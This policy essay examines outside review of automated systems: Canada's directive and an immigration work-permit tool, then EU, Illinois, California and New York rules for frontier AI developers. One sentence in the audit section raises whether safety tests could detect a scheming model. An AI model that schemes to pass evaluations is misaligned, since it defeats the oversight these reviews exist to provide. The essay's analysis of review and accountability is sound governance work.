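Departments once did not have to release their reviews or do them at any set time, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Until recently, a department could also skip the review if it published the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. A draft of later amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), removed that option. This was a good change because referees judge whether a paper deserves publication, not whether a department is ready to use the system on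 applicants.

### The review of a work-permit tool

In November 2023 Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) announced a tool for International Experience Canada, a programme that lets young people from other countries work and travel in Canada. IRCC's *Automation to speed up processing of International Experience Canada work permits* (2023) explains that the tool sorts applications by complexity and approves the eligibility of routine ones, while officers handle the rest.

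IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* is an executive summary of a review by data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. The reviewers came from outside the immigration department but from inside the same government, which the directive allows. They could presumably get access to the data more easily than a university could, but they were less likely than, for example, a refugee lawyer to question whether immigration decisions are suitable for automation.

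The tool shows why the government's questions about data matter. In a separate analysis of how the tool would affect different groups, IRCC relied mainly on applications from the 2023 season that were still open. These showed how the tool would sort people, but not whether officers would have agreed with it, because the cases had not been decided. IRCC therefore also used closed applications from 2019 and 2022 to see whether approval and refusal rates would change. That comparison depends on applicants in those years resembling later ones. The pandemic came between the two seasons, so a reviewer would have good reason to ask for each year's results separately.

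The fallback of sending complex cases to officers needs similar attention. It protects applicants from an automated refusal based on unusual circumstances, but it doesn't catch mistaken approvals, since those applicants have no reason to complain. Amsterdam had the same difficulty with applications that neither its model nor its caseworkers had flagged. IRCC says that it regularly reviews its tools to make sure the results match those of a full human review. If officers re-examined 300 randomly chosen automatic approvals and agreed with all of them, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, or up to 100 mistakes in 10,000 approvals. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often officers make the same mistake, which IRCC could measure by giving some applications to two officers.

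Faster processing may also be unfair to some applicants. Applications in some categories, including International Co-op, always go to an officer because of Canada's agreements with other countries. If automation shortens the wait only for other categories, an applicant's nationality may affect how long a decision takes. In response, the department could have officers spend the time saved by automation on the categories that they must review.

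Readers cannot tell what happened to the reviewers' objections. The files listed for the *International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* are the impact assessment, the analysis of effects on different groups, and the peer review, with no separate response from the department. OpenAI published more about which recommendations it had rejected, although it had no legal duty to answer its reviewers.

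The timing also limited public debate. The Open Government Portal lists the record's release date as 7 November 2023, the day IRCC announced the tool. A department can satisfy a rule to publish "prior to the system's production" by publishing shortly before launch, which leaves outsiders no time to respond. Requiring at least 30 days between publication and launch would give researchers and applicants' lawyers a chance to comment.

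### How well departments comply

The government does not appear to have published how many of the systems that need a review have had one. The portal gives only a rough impression. Two of six records from the immigration department have the keyword "Peer Review". The other four may describe Level I systems, which do not need a review, or the keyword may have been left out, so these records do not show how many systems lack a required review.

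Some published reviews fit the current rules poorly. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) for a system that sorts visitor visa applications comes with a review that the National Research Council wrote in 2018, before the directive took effect. The reviewers could not have checked compliance with the directive, and IRCC acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in it. Reusing the review was still better than publishing nothing. A similar system for people who want to extend a visit has a more conventional review. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* includes an executive summary by Shared Services Canada, the government's computing agency.

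Reviews may also appear later than the other documents. Transport Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2024) for a system that detects dangerous air cargo was initially listed without a review. By April 2026, a listing for the same system included a *Peer Review Assessment Report Summary*. If Transport Canada was still testing the system in between, it did nothing wrong. The portal would be more useful if each record gave the system's level and the dates of its review and launch, so that anyone could check whether the review came before the launch.

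The Canadian government has had trouble finding out which AI systems its departments use. It released an early version of a register of these systems in 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Officials compiled the register partly from impact assessments, but also from freedom of information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. If they needed those other sources to find systems, some departments may not have completed the impact assessment questionnaire when they should have.

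Outside researchers have looked mostly at the questionnaire. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, found that bodies including the federal police and the veterans' department had used it and its designers had repeatedly revised it. These findings show that departments take part and that the government responds to criticism of the process, but not how many systems have escaped assessment or whether reviewers changed any of the systems they examined.

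The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed ways to increase and verify compliance. Under the draft text, departments would send the Secretariat a summary of how a system met the requirements before launching it, and the Secretariat would monitor compliance and publish an annual overview. The draft also dropped the section on consequences for breaking the rules, although the government may still be able to act under its general powers. The government amended the directive in June 2025. Better monitoring should help, but a department whose review is late may still face few consequences beyond embarrassment.

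### Rules for frontier AI developers

Canada's directive applies only to the federal government. A proposed law that would have covered AI companies lapsed when Parliament dissolved before the 2025 election (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026, *Canada Trends and Developments*). The main examples of legal duties on AI developers are in Europe and the United States.

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable AI models. Following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a recognised way to meet these duties. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for severe risks, in addition to doing their own tests.

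A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. This avoids repeating months of work for a minor update. But developers can misjudge which updates are minor. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to change little, but withdrew it within days.

The code also excuses a developer that looks early for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. It gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. Some such exception is necessary because a shortage of evaluators could otherwise stop a safe model from launching. However, a developer could cause the shortage itself by offering too little time, poor access or strict limits on publication. The EU could prevent this by requiring developers to publish the terms they offered.

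The outside evaluators cannot block a launch, but the developer also reports to the EU's AI Office, which can demand information and, since August 2026, enforce the rules. The AI Act allows the authorities to restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Withdrawal would have little effect on a model like gpt-oss, because people have already downloaded its weights.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Because the audits are annual, they don't have to precede any particular launch, and a developer that releases a model every two months could release six between audits.

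The value of these audits will depend on the standard auditors use. If they check whether a company follows its own safety framework, a company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that made detailed promises. Auditors could also confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised without asking whether those tests could detect a scheming model. That confirmation would still be useful, and auditors might also find incidents the company had missed, just as Anthropic found incidents it had missed when it searched its own records.

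California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they need not use any. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), they will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

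These duties can still help critics. A published framework gives them something specific to question, and an incident report can show that an earlier assumption was false. But an incident report comes after something has gone wrong, and nobody has to answer a critic who finds a fault in the framework.

| Rule | Does outside review reach the design? | Does it come before launch? | Can the reviewer delay a launch? |
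|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Yes, along with compliance | Yes, on Levels II to IV | No, but officials must consider the findings |
| EU code of practice | Partly, through tests of the model for severe risks | Yes, with exceptions | No, but the AI Office can act against a model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably only so far as the developer's own framework does | Not necessarily, because audits are annual | Annual audits give no obvious opportunity |
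| California SB 53 | No outside review required | Publication only | No reviewer |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside review required | Publication only | No reviewer |

Canada's review covers the broadest range of questions about a system, but applies only to the government's own departments. The European evaluators examine much more powerful models, mainly to see whether they could cause severe harm. Neither rule lets a reviewer have a project stopped because it is a bad idea, a power that Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted.

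### Whether review should be a legal duty

The best argument for requiring outside review by law is that a developer cannot cancel the review when the criticism becomes unwelcome. A legal requirement also applies to developers that would never invite a reviewer. Without one, a company that delays a launch for outside review may lose customers to a competitor that skips it, so even developers that value criticism have a reason to keep the review short.

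Governments can also withdraw a duty to get outside review. US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on bank models with a version that examiners cannot enforce by criticism alone. The Treasury Board can amend the Canadian directive without a vote in Parliament. A statute is harder to change, but legislators can still weaken it, and regulators might not use their legal powers.

Compulsory review can become box-ticking, because it is much harder to require reviewers to be curious than to require a review. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* gives reviewers a drop-down menu and a space for comments beside each question. Under time pressure, a reviewer could choose the favourable option every time and still produce a document that satisfies the directive. JPMorgan's model reviewers also completed the required process, and approved a model that they knew depended on error-prone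 spreadsheets.

Publishing the report, the response and the reviewer's name is the most practical protection against undemanding reviews, because other experts can then see when a reviewer asked nothing difficult. Canada already requires reviewers to put their names and affiliations in the full report, but a department may publish just a summary instead. Publishing the response would take little extra work, since the department has to write it anyway.

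There may also be too few qualified reviewers. Evaluating a frontier model takes rare skills, and developers hire many of the people who have them. If several governments require outside evaluation at once, developers may have to choose between waiting for a good evaluator and hiring a poor one. The exception in the EU code allows for this shortage but doesn't fix it. In the longer run, a legal duty could help by creating steady demand, giving universities and firms a reason to train evaluators. Until then, governments could require review only for the systems with the most serious effects, as Canada tries to do with its levels.

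Delay can also hurt developers and the public. Three months is a short time for a benefits system that may run for a decade, but a frontier developer may have a newer model ready by then. If the work-permit tool is accurate, each month of review means another month of slow decisions for applicants. Reviewers can avoid much of the delay by examining the plan, the data and the fallbacks while engineers are still building the system. Only the final tests have to wait for the finished version.

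Canada has the longest record and could settle some of this argument with documents it already holds. The Secretariat could collect every review since 2019 and the department's response, then count how many major issues reviewers raised, how many led to a change, and how long each launch was delayed. If reviewers rarely raised a major issue, the Secretariat could ask other experts to review a few of the same systems to learn whether the designs were good or the reviews were shallow.
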